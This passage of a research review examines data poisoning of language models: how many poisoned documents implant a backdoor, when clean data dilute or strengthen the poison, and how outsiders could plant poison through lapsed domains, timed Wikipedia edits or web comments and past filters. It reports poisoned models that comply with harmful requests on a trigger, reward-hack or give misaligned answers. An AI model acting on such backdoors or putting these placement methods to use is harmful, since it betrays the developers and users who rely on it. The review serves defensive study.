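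This study and the one by Hu and colleagues seem to disagree about the effect of model size, but the two groups measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared each model before and after fine-tuning, and found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect. The agents' backdoors were stronger in larger models at the end of post-training. They had barely shown after pretraining, because the models hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation with a user, and emerged only with the first step of post-training. We therefore can't tell from their final strength whether the larger models had learned more from the poison in the first place or forgotten less of it later.

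The kind of damage may also matter. Clean fine-tuning teaches a model to answer ordinary questions, such as which car to buy, but includes no examples of a secret trigger. It may therefore remove damage that affects ordinary answers and leave damage that appears only after a trigger. This would also explain why 2,000 well-targeted examples erased Pythia's habit of switching to German. But the two studies also differ in the poison, the amount of text per parameter and the fine-tuning data, so this explanation is uncertain.

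A preference for Boeing is fairly harmless. Alber and colleagues examined a more dangerous case, medical misinformation, in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*.

### General loss of quality

To study how poison affects a model's performance on ordinary text, Halder and colleagues trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text poisoned with a trigger followed by either gibberish or a sudden switch into French. They measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, and ignored what happened after the trigger. Because they wanted visible damage to the whole model, they used larger shares of poison than most studies of attacks do.

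The results roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the poison share and C is a constant. The exponent a determines how much dilution helps. If a is 2, cutting the share tenfold makes the damage 100 times smaller. If a is 1, the damage shrinks tenfold, and if a is close to zero, it hardly shrinks at all.

A simple argument predicts an exponent of 2. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and that its loss on clean data is a bowl, ½hθ², with its lowest point at zero. Near that point, the loss on the poison has some slope g. Training on the mixture minimises

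(1 − ε) × ½hθ² + ε × gθ,

and the minimum lies at

θ = −εg / ((1 − ε)h).

For small ε, the poison therefore moves the parameter a distance of about εg/h, in proportion to the share. But the bottom of a bowl is nearly flat, so a small move raises the clean loss very little:

½h × (εg/h)² = ε²g²/(2h).

When the damage is small, Δ roughly equals this rise in loss. Halder and colleagues prove the same for any number of parameters, as long as the losses are smooth and the clean model is at a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. In the neuron that Seddik and Seddik analysed, clean accuracy also changed with the square of the share.

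Real models did not behave this way, as their fitted exponents were not whole numbers and changed during training. Halder and colleagues describe the exponents as starting near 1, then falling towards zero in smaller models and rising in larger ones. At the end of each model's planned training, larger models had higher exponents. Dilution would therefore protect the general quality of larger models better than that of smaller ones, though still less well than we would expect from the simple argument.

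Part of the reason is that developers stop training before a model reaches the bottom of the bowl. On a slope, a small push changes the height in proportion to the push, which gives an exponent of 1. Halder and colleagues argue that another part is that a model's loss is steeper in some directions than in others. Training quickly settles the steep directions and may barely touch the flat ones. In a model with 168 million parameters, they estimated that the fraction of directions flatter than some level x shrinks only as about x^0.33. Directions a thousand times flatter are then only about ten times rarer, so there is always much left to learn.

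In their account, longer training has two opposite effects. It reduces the clean signal that the model has yet to learn, in proportion to T^(−β) for a training time T, and it lets the poison push the model further along the flat directions, in proportion to T^γ. The resulting damage contains one term that grows with ε and another that grows with ε²:

damage ≈ ε × T^(γ−β) + ½ε² × T^(2γ),

leaving out constants. The two terms are of similar size when T is about ε^(−1/(β+γ)). Substituting that time into either term gives an exponent of

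a = 2β/(β + γ),

which lies between 1 and 2 if β is larger than γ. With the simplest choices that Halder and colleagues suggest for the unknown quantities, and their estimate of 0.33, the formula gives about 1.14. Under that exponent, a tenfold dilution would reduce the damage about 14-fold.

They present this as a possible mechanism and say that several of its assumptions are untested. One weakness is that the formula for a assumes longer training when there is less poison, whereas the experiments compare models after equal training. With T fixed, the damage is a weighted sum of ε and ε², which can look like a fractional power of ε over a limited range. For example, if the damage were ε + 100ε², raising the share from 0.1% to 1% would increase it 18-fold, which looks like an exponent of 1.26. Such a sum also can't produce an exponent below 1, so the small models' results still need a better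 explanation.

Like the experiments on agents, these experiments can't separate the effect of the poison's share of the training data from the effect of its total amount. At any given point in training, all versions of a model have trained on the same number of tokens, so halving the share also halves the amount. The claim that the share is what matters comes from the theory, in which only the proportions of the mixture affect the result.

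### Does the local share fit all three?

If the local share (the poisoned fraction of the relevant documents) explained all three results, clean data would protect a model against a particular kind of damage only to the extent that they covered the same subject matter as the poison.

This works well for ordinary text and for triggers that honest writers never use. The gibberish experiments on backdoors and on general quality used similar poison, a trigger followed by nonsense. On inputs with the trigger, the local share stays at 100%, and the attack succeeded at every corpus size. On ordinary text, the local share is tiny and falls as the developer adds clean documents. Adding clean data can therefore reduce the harm that poisoned files do to general quality without weakening the backdoor that the same files create.

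But the local share doesn't predict how strong an attack will be, since it was 100% even for the 100 documents that failed. The number of examples a model needs varies with the behaviour, the model and the later training. In the agent experiments, honest text might have contained the ordinary-looking trigger but didn't contain the unusual one, so the local share can't have been higher for the ordinary-looking trigger. Yet that trigger worked about nine times as often in the largest model. It appeared in the user's own request, while the unusual one sat in material attached to an unrelated task, and that difference may have mattered more than anything in the corpus. Hu and colleagues didn't vary the volume of clean text, so it's unknown whether dilution would work better against the ordinary-looking trigger, as the local share implies.

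Slanted beliefs are the hardest case to judge. If the web contained many honest comparisons of Boeing and Airbus, a corpus ten times as large should have contained about ten times as many, and the same amount of poison should have had much less effect. In most of the matched pairs, it had about the same effect. One explanation is that few web pages make such comparisons directly, which would leave the poison's local share high in every corpus. The other is that the larger models learned more from each poisoned example. Counting the relevant honest pages in the training data would help decide between them, but a better test would be to train models of one size on corpora of different sizes with the same amount of poison.

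Halder and colleagues also solved a simplified problem exactly, and it shows how much the coverage of a subject could matter. A learner has to estimate a great many separate quantities, and each example bears on only one of them. Extreme examples are rare but informative, so the learner limits how far any one example can pull an estimate, and sets that limit as well as possible. If each quantity has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned one can dominate it, and the damage grows as

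ε^(q/(q+2)),

where a higher q means that extreme examples are rarer. If each quantity has plenty of clean examples, they outweigh the poison everywhere, and the damage grows as

ε^(2−2/q).

At q = 4, cutting the poison share tenfold reduces the damage about 32-fold when every quantity is well covered, but less than fivefold when coverage is thin.

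## Fine-tuning experiments, including cases where clean data strengthen poison

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can more easily keep the poison fixed and vary the amount of clean data. Adding clean data made no difference in some of these experiments, weakened the attack in others, and made it much stronger in a few. The effect depends a lot on how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones.

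### Clean data that made no difference

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests, but added poisoned examples that trained it to comply whenever a trigger was present. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate was about the same at every dataset size, much as 250 poisoned documents had been enough for every corpus in pretraining.

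Each dataset mixed ordinary questions and answers, harmful requests paired with refusals, and poisoned examples. The team always used as many refusals as poisoned examples, so half of the harmful requests were poisoned in every dataset, and the larger datasets added only ordinary questions and answers. The experiment shows that adding ordinary instruction data doesn't weaken this backdoor, but it didn't test the effect of a hundred times as many refusals.

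A second experiment comes closer to testing that. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. The clean examples were English questions and answers from the same collection as the poisoned ones, so all of them were relevant to the task. The attack success rate still passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The team fitted a formula to these results,

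attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k),

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the poison count. Under this formula, making the dataset 100 times larger, from 1,000 examples to 100,000, raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about 17%. An automated search picked the formula, and others might fit as well. The learning rate, which controls how far training moves the parameters at each step, mattered much more. Lowering it 16-fold raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

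Clean data did help when they came in a separate block. After 10,000 clean examples, Llama needed more poison to learn the backdoor than after 1,000. The team has no good explanation for why this differs from the result for Pythia, where earlier clean pretraining gave no resistance. When the clean examples came last, they eventually brought the attack success rate close to zero.

Clean sources can also fail to protect a model because they never mention the attacker's subject. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on ten datasets of about 500 examples each and put poison in only five of them. The poison made the models treat any text containing a chosen name as positive or harmless. With enough poison (they tried 20 to 400 examples), models with 3 and 11 billion parameters misjudged nearly all the negative texts that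 contained the name, across thirteen tasks absent from the training data. The five clean datasets probably said little or nothing about that name, so a large share of the examples that mentioned it were still poisoned.

### Clean data that weakened the attack

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* trains a model on people's preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a *reward model* to predict which one they would choose. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned up to 10% of about 42,500 comparisons so that the reward model would prefer harmful responses when a trigger was present.

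Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer response to a triggered prompt from 73% to 43%. But the backdoor reached the final language model only when about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, were poisoned. In the second stage, the attacker no longer supplies responses. The language model has to produce a harmful response itself and receive a high score for it, which happens more often when more of the prompts contain the trigger.

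As in the pretraining experiments on agents, the share and the count of poisoned prompts rose together, so this result doesn't show that dilution works. In another comparison, two passes over data with 3% poison gave the model more poisoned prompts in total than one pass at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the share matters more than the count, but the second pass only repeated the same prompts, which may teach a model less than new ones would.

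Poisoning 3% of the data was also enough to implant a backdoor in a single pass when all the poison was about murder, but the backdoor then worked mainly on that topic. A higher local share would explain this, since concentrating the poison on one topic raises the poisoned fraction of that topic's examples well above 3%.

Work on *subliminal learning* gives stronger evidence that clean data can weaken poison. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's text even though the text is unrelated to the trait. For example, a "student" model can acquire a fondness for owls from lists of numbers written by a "teacher" model that likes owls. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues (2025) in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost stopped the transfer. The clean examples would have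 directly contradicted the poisoned ones if nothing in the prompts showed which teacher had written each response.

### Model size

The pretraining experiments couldn't fully separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean data. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of size separately. It fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Depending on the dataset, the poison taught a model to comply with harmful requests, to show bias against a politician, or, when the prompt gave a certain year, to write insecure code.

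An automated judge scored each kind of bad behaviour from 0 to 1. In a model with ten times as many parameters, poisoning typically raised the score for harmful compliance by about 0.15 more and the score for political bias by about 0.09 more. For insecure code, the difference was 0.06, which could be chance. In one model family, Gemma-2, larger versions learned less from the poison.

These results support the idea that larger models learn more from each poisoned example. Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their 3-billion-parameter model misjudged more than twice as many texts as their 770-million-parameter model. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but that is a much narrower range. The lowest poison share that Bowen and colleagues tested, 0.5%, is thousands of times higher than the share in the largest pretraining run, so we don't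 know how much model size offset the dilution in that run.

### Clean data that strengthened the attack

In the experiments described so far, adding clean data either weakened the attack or had little effect on it. But Clarke and colleagues found cases where poison had little or no effect until they added clean data. They named this *homeopathic learning*, after the false belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

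Their main experiment used subliminal learning with a trigger. A teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The same model, without those instructions, wrote similar lists for users with other names or no name. None of the lists contained any German. A student trained only on 5,000 of Michael's lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists to the training data, reducing the poison share from 100% to 4.8%, the student answered 72% of prompts from Michael in German, and none from anyone else.

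The team found the same pattern in three other settings that did not involve subliminal learning:

| Behaviour | Poison without added clean data | With added clean data | Same model, no trigger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Reads other digits as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

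In the second row, the poison was 600 answers that used outdated bird names, again for a user called Michael. The 20,000 clean answers used current ones. The 19th-century persona then appeared in answers to general questions unrelated to birds. The automated judge was lenient. When the researchers checked 220 answers from a second model that the judge had counted as showing the persona, only about 56% did so coherently. Most of the others contained just a few old-fashioned fragments.

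The third row concerns *reward hacking*, which means exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing it well. The poisoned examples came with an *inoculation prompt*, an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour. Developers train with such prompts so that the model won't misbehave when the instruction is absent. When all 970 examples in the dataset were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned, for example by recommending crimes or dangerous acts, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 194 of the 970 were poisoned, the figure rose to 15.7%, so cutting the poison by four fifths made the damage worse.

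The last row comes from a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits. The poison consisted of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label "7". The training data also included 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. With this training data, the network rarely classified a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7. It did so 60.5% of the time when the team added 9,000 ordinary images of 0 to 4 to the training data.

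Adding data often means training for longer, which might have explained the result. To check this, the team trained a student on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture, and the student still never answered in German. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, German answers never exceeded 4%. The team didn't repeat this check for intermediate amounts of clean data. In the reward-hacking and digit experiments, every run had the same number of steps. With clean images added, the digit network saw each poisoned image about 8 times instead of 38, but learned the backdoor better.

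### Which clean data have this effect

To strengthen the poison, the clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones but lack both the trigger and the trait. When general instruction data replaced all the clean number lists, the rate of German answers fell back to zero. General instruction data did not bring out the 19th-century persona either. In the digit experiment, adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, instead of images of 0 to 4, lowered the error rate slightly, to 6.2%.

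Reward hacking was a partial exception. With 20% of the examples poisoned, these were the rates of misaligned answers for different kinds of clean data:

| Clean data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---:|
| The original model's answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions | 9.7% |
| Programming instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| None (all examples poisoned) | 6.7% |
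| Mathematics word problems | 6.0% |

Unrelated data also don't eliminate the effect if some similar clean data remain. Replacing half of the clean number lists with general instructions lowered the rate of German answers from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the responses.

The attack still needs a minimum amount of poison. Alongside 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect, 500 produced German answers 18% of the time, and 5,000 did so 72% of the time. Near this minimum, extra clean data eventually diluted the poison. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rate of German answers in any run fell from 24% with 25,000 clean lists to 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the attack stayed strong even with 400,000 clean ones.

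The decline began at roughly the point where the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example. That can't be a general limit, because the poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments were much further apart and still produced a backdoor.

Some poison is harmful by itself, and adding clean data only changes where the harm appears. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 1,500 examples of reckless financial advice, after which 19% to 25% of its answers to other questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 general instructions cut this to between 3% and 6%, about the same as before training. But when the reckless advice came with a trigger, adding the same clean data still left about half of the model's answers misaligned with the trigger and almost none without it. A developer who tested the model only without the trigger would wrongly conclude that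 the clean data had removed the problem.

### Why contrast can matter more than dilution

In the German experiment, every poisoned example combined a task (a request for numbers) with a trigger (a message from Michael), so a model could link the trait to either one. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on poison links the trait mainly to the task. The trait then stays hidden in ordinary conversations, where nobody asks for a list of numbers. When clean examples are added, the task also occurs without the trait, so Michael's name becomes the better predictor of the trait.

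They turned this idea into a simple regression model. Set the full strength of the trait to 1. Let u be the part that the model links to the task and v the part that it links to the trigger. For a dataset with n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, training minimises

n_p(1 − u − v)² + q·n_c·u² + a·u² + c·v².

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, where u and v should add up to 1. The second is the error on the clean examples, which contain the task but not the trait, so u should be zero. q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The last two terms are penalties that keep the student close to the original model. The penalty a is much smaller than c because linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change in the model than linking it to the trigger, since the task takes up most of the prompt and the trigger is a single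 name.

At the minimum,

(a + q·n_c)u = c·v = n_p(1 − u − v).

Solving this for v gives the formula in the paper, which calls the result L:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

L is the fraction of the trait that the model shows in a conversation that contains the trigger but not the task. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is zero and L stays at about 0.03 no matter how many are added.

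The formula also implies that the first clean examples have most of the effect. Adding 5,000 raises L to 0.63, and adding another 95,000 raises it only to 0.76. This may explain why Souly and colleagues found that more clean data made no difference. Even their smallest datasets contained clean examples that resembled the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger, so the model could already learn what the trigger did.

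The local share can't explain homeopathic learning, because it is 100% on triggered inputs with or without clean data. It measures how much evidence contradicts the poison, but not whether the model can learn which feature of the poison matters.

The regression model predicts that poison without clean data has almost no effect in any quantity, but training on 200,000 poisoned lists alone made a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, answer Michael in German every time. For a fixed number of examples and identical tasks, the regression predicts the strongest effect when half of the examples are poisoned, but the effect in the main experiment peaked at around 30%. The regression also leaves out batches and the training algorithm, although Gemma never answered in German when trained with a simpler algorithm.

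### What this means for mixing sources

Data from one supplier often share a template, a tag or a style. If that supplier's data also carry a hidden trait, and similar data from other suppliers don't, the model can learn to show the trait only when it sees the shared format. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains one model on the outputs of several specialised models. If one of those has an unwanted trait, the new model might show it only in that specialist's field, which a general safety test wouldn't cover.

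We can use their formula to compare two ways of adding sources. Suppose one source is corrupt, all the sources cover the same task, and only the corrupt one has the trigger. With the same illustrative constants, L comes to:

| Number of sources | Each source has 5,000 examples | All sources together have 30,000 examples |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
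| 100 | 0.77 | 0.17 |

If each new source adds to the dataset, the backdoor keeps getting stronger. If the developer divides a dataset of fixed size among more sources, the backdoor is strongest with a few sources and then weakens, because the corrupt source supplies fewer examples. These figures illustrate the formula and don't predict how a real model would behave. They leave out the decline that Clarke and colleagues saw when poison became very rare.

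Several corrupt sources could also coexist without interfering. Clarke and colleagues trained one student on data from five teachers, each with a different language and trigger name, along with a shared set of clean lists. The student learned all five backdoors when the names were typical of each language, such as Pierre and Carlos, but only two when they were ordinary American names.

Testing each source separately may therefore miss a backdoor that appears only after mixing. A more realistic test would combine a sample of the new source with similar data from trusted ones, but it would still miss the backdoor if no prompt included the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger could at least try prompts in the source's format.

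Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that identify a source, or making them the same everywhere, before mixing the data. They didn't test this, but when they removed the names from every example, the rate of German answers fell to zero in all nine settings. Developers could still make the comparisons between sources described earlier if they recorded each document's origin outside the text. A source's subject matter or writing style might also work as a trigger, and either would be much harder to remove.

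Nobody knows how common homeopathic learning is outside these experiments. The language models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the team constructed the poison themselves. Almost all the language-model runs used *low-rank adaptation*, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Gemma still learned the German backdoor when the team trained all its parameters, but lost it again in six of nine runs. The team didn't test pretraining. A web corpus normally contains plenty of text that resembles any poisoned page but lacks the trigger, so the contrast would usually be present from the start of pretraining.

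### One source or four

The experiments above varied the amount of clean data but not the number of sources. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) varied the number of sources, though without an attacker or planted poison. Schaffelder and Gatt took about 15,000 questions that people had answered and had language models write new answers. One Llama model answered every question in the single-source datasets, while four models from different companies shared the questions in the multi-source datasets. They made both kinds of dataset with small, medium and large source models, then fine-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the results.

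Using four sources preserved more variety in the models' writing and made them better at predicting human text. The effect on safety was less consistent. Even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals, so the researchers gave the models harmful questions combined with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around refusals. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and for quality. Answers that scored at least 4 on both fell in the paper's "danger zone".

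For the 8-billion-parameter model, 39.4% of all answers to these prompts were in the danger zone. The version trained on a single small source produced 36.3% of these dangerous answers. If the four versions compared (single-source, multi-source, human-written data and no fine-tuning) had been equally prone to them, each would have produced 25%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the version trained on a single small source produced 44.2% of the dangerous answers. So when the source models were small, using several seemed safer than using one.

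Larger source models reversed this pattern. As the source models grew, the multi-source versions of the 70-billion-parameter model gave dangerous answers more often, while the single-source versions gave them less often with medium sources than with small ones. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that each large model handles harmful requests in its own consistent way, and that mixing several of them gives the fine-tuned model conflicting signals. They didn't test this explanation directly.

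These percentages are also hard to interpret because they are each version's share of the dangerous answers, and one version's share can rise just because another version became safer. The single source was always a Llama model, like the models being trained, so the conditions differed both in the number of sources and in how familiar the writing was to those models. Schaffelder and Gatt say they can't separate the effect of more sources from that of mixing different styles and safety training, and suggest that future work hold those constant.

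## How much an outsider can place in a web-scale corpus

In the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, but an outside attacker has to get it onto web pages that the developer collects. How hard that is depends on who controls the pages and what the developer does after collecting them.

### Lapsed domains and timed edits

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured two ways an outsider can place data in a web-scale corpus. The first is to buy lapsed domains. Large image datasets often consist of links, and when a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy it and control what its links return. In the ten datasets they studied, between 0.29% and 6.5% of the images were on lapsed domains. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the LAION-400M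 dataset, or about 40,000 images.

To test whether such a small share could do harm, the team replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the collection, in a private copy and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. The team also checked two collections for real attacks of this kind and found no signs of any.

Six of the collections have since added cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of each file that change if the file changes. Someone who downloads an image can compare its hash with the published one and discard the image if they differ. This catches images that were changed after the curator saw them, but it may also discard many harmless ones. Of 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their hashes. A strict check would have discarded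 the other 62%, though a site may only have resized or recompressed them. Three collections that appeared after the team first released its findings had no hashes.

Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so someone who buys a lapsed domain can't alter the copies already stored but can change what the next crawl collects. There is no trusted original to check the new copy against.

The second way to insert text was through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever an article contained at that moment. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from 18 months of edit records that well-timed changes could have reached the snapshot in 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and most were higher than for English. English Wikipedia has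 about seven million articles, so 6.5% is about 450,000. The team expected editing limits and bans to stop an attacker long before they changed that many, but a thousandth of that number would still exceed the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor.

They proposed taking articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while moderators review recent edits. Lengthening the review window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught in time from about 50% to 90%. It is unclear whether Wikipedia has adopted either idea. Wikimedia Phabricator's public task record *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) documents the end of mid-month snapshots, which halves an attacker's opportunities. The change includes neither a random order nor a review period, and the documentation for Wikimedia Enterprise's *Snapshot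 API* still gives a fixed monthly date.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern corpus. Graf and colleagues studied comment sections on ordinary web pages, which give outsiders far more places to add text. They searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive for comment sections. In saved copies of the pages that had them, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers, without posting anything on real websites. They then ran the copies through the public tools used to build Olmo 3's corpus.

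| Step | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---:|---:|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them. Removing duplicate documents made no further difference. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%, so whether a page passed depended mostly on the rest of its content. Graf and colleagues also had a language model reword the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly increase how many survived.

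The inclusion probability is therefore about 0.13%. All of Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in the same corpus, so an attacker who reached every page with comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the first is a fraction of crawled pages and the second is a fraction of the documents left after filtering. As a fraction of filtered documents, the attacker's maximum would be even larger. But nobody could reach every page, so it is more useful to estimate how many attempts a small attack would take.

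To get 250 documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000, randomly chosen pages. Only about 6,500 of those pages would have comments, and automated accounts could handle that many.

Other facts make the attack harder. In a larger sample, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments had a form for commenting without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the number of pages needed would rise to about 840,000. The estimate also leaves out spam filters and moderators, whose work doesn't show in a saved page. If these removed nine in ten of the attacker's comments, the attacker would need more than eight million pages.

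The planted comments were also much shorter than the 250 poisoned documents in the backdoor experiments, averaging 37.5 words (perhaps 50 tokens) compared with about 1,700 tokens. So 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much poisoned text, and nobody has tested whether that would be enough to create a backdoor. For slanted beliefs, the training experiments by Graf and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Their smallest dose for the largest model was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At a success rate of 0.13%, placing that many would mean trying about eight million pages. After ordinary fine-tuning, that dose shifted the model's preferences by only 2.3 percentage points.

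A persistent operator could probably get a few hundred comments into a corpus like this one, but whether those comments would change a finished model is much less certain. The estimate comes from a single open pipeline and may not apply to commercial developers, who use their own crawlers and filters. Attackers may find it easier to saturate languages with less text online, where each planted page makes up a larger share of the total.

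Advertisements also place an outsider's words on other people's pages, but none of the more than one million advertising slots in the crawled pages contained a text advertisement. Of these slots, 92.9% were empty placeholders, which a browser fills only when someone opens the page. Even when the team loaded 10,000 pages in full, none of the text they could extract came from an advertiser.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training, which removes some kinds of poison better than others. Graf and colleagues tested this on about 250 to 300 poisoned documents of each kind. Gibberish after a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents. When the poison paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the answer survived in 70% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%. A plain claim that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the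 claim. Rewriting therefore seems a fairly strong defence against backdoors with artificial triggers, provided the developer doesn't also train on the originals.

### What happens as the number of sources grows

As in the earlier example of 10 and 100 sources, adding sources makes it more likely that at least one is compromised. A simple model shows when this outweighs the benefit of each source supplying a smaller share of the data. Suppose a corpus has S sources of equal size, an attacker compromises each one independently with probability p, and a compromised source contains only poisoned data. If K sources are compromised, the poisoned share of the corpus is K/S, and its expected value is p regardless of the number of sources.

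If the attack needs only a fixed count of documents and any one source can hold that many, it succeeds whenever K is at least 1. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − p)^S.

If the damage is proportional to the poison share, the expected damage is simply p. If it grows as the square of the share, the expected damage is the square of the average share plus its variance:

p² + p(1 − p)/S.

In this table, p is 1%. A value of 100% means a successful attack in the first case and the damage from a fully poisoned corpus in the other two.

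| Sources | Damage needs a fixed count | Damage proportional to share | Damage grows as the square of share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 0.11% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 0.020% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1% | 0.011% |

With one source, the developer has a 1% chance that the whole corpus is compromised. With 1,000 sources, about ten are compromised at any time, so the corpus almost always contains a little poison but almost never contains much. Adding sources therefore hurts the developer if a little poison is enough for the attack, and helps if only heavy poisoning does serious harm. If damage is proportional to the poisoned share, the developer gains nothing on average but avoids the worst outcomes. The third column can't fall below p², or 0.01%, so most of the benefit comes from the first hundred sources.

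General loss of quality probably falls between the last two columns. Halder and colleagues' formula gives an exponent of about 1.14, so going from one source to 100 would cut the expected damage only from 1% to about 0.57%.

In the model, all sources are equally secure. In practice, a developer who already uses the large, well-run sites can expand only by adding smaller, less protected ones. If the first ten sources each have a 1% chance of being compromised and the next 90 each have a 2% chance, the expected poison share rises from 1% to 1.9%. Adding sources then raises the expected damage even if damage grows only in proportion to the poison share.

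When an attack needs a fixed number of documents, capping how many each source can contribute forces the attacker to compromise more sources, but the cap protects less as the number of sources grows. If an attack needs 250 documents and the developer takes at most 50 from any source, the attacker has to compromise five. With 100 sources, the chance of that is about 0.3%, compared with 63% without a cap, but those sources would supply only 5,000 documents in all. With 1,000 sources, the chance rises to 97%, and a web-scale corpus would need millions of sources. The cap still makes the attacker do five times the work, which matters if each source takes real effort to compromise.

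### Whether filters and deduplication catch poison

A developer could accept poisoned sources if the cleaning stage reliably removed the poison. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested this with material that opponents of AI already serve to web crawlers. Some of it comes from Poison Fountain, a service that generates readable text and code with deliberate errors. The rest comes from *tarpits*, programs that trap a crawler in an endless series of generated pages.

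In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three such sites. The researchers then searched two earlier crawls in FineWeb, a public training corpus, and found one tarpit page among more than 443 million documents. Common Crawl had captured 36 pages from that tarpit in the same two crawls, so filtering and deduplication seem to have removed nearly all of them.

Filtering did much worse on code. Three people checked 164 of Poison Fountain's code samples by hand and found errors such as broken logic or misused functions in 66.5%. The public cleaning recipe for StarCoder2, a code model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the checked samples it kept, 65.2% had errors, almost the same share as before filtering. The recipe checks whether code has the right form, which Poison Fountain's code does have. StarCoder2's data come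 from public repositories, so the test assumes that someone uploads the code to one.

The results for text varied with the cleaning recipe:

| Text | Kept by FineWeb's recipe | Kept by C4's | Kept by DCLM's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, a tarpit | 5.6–6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary crawled pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

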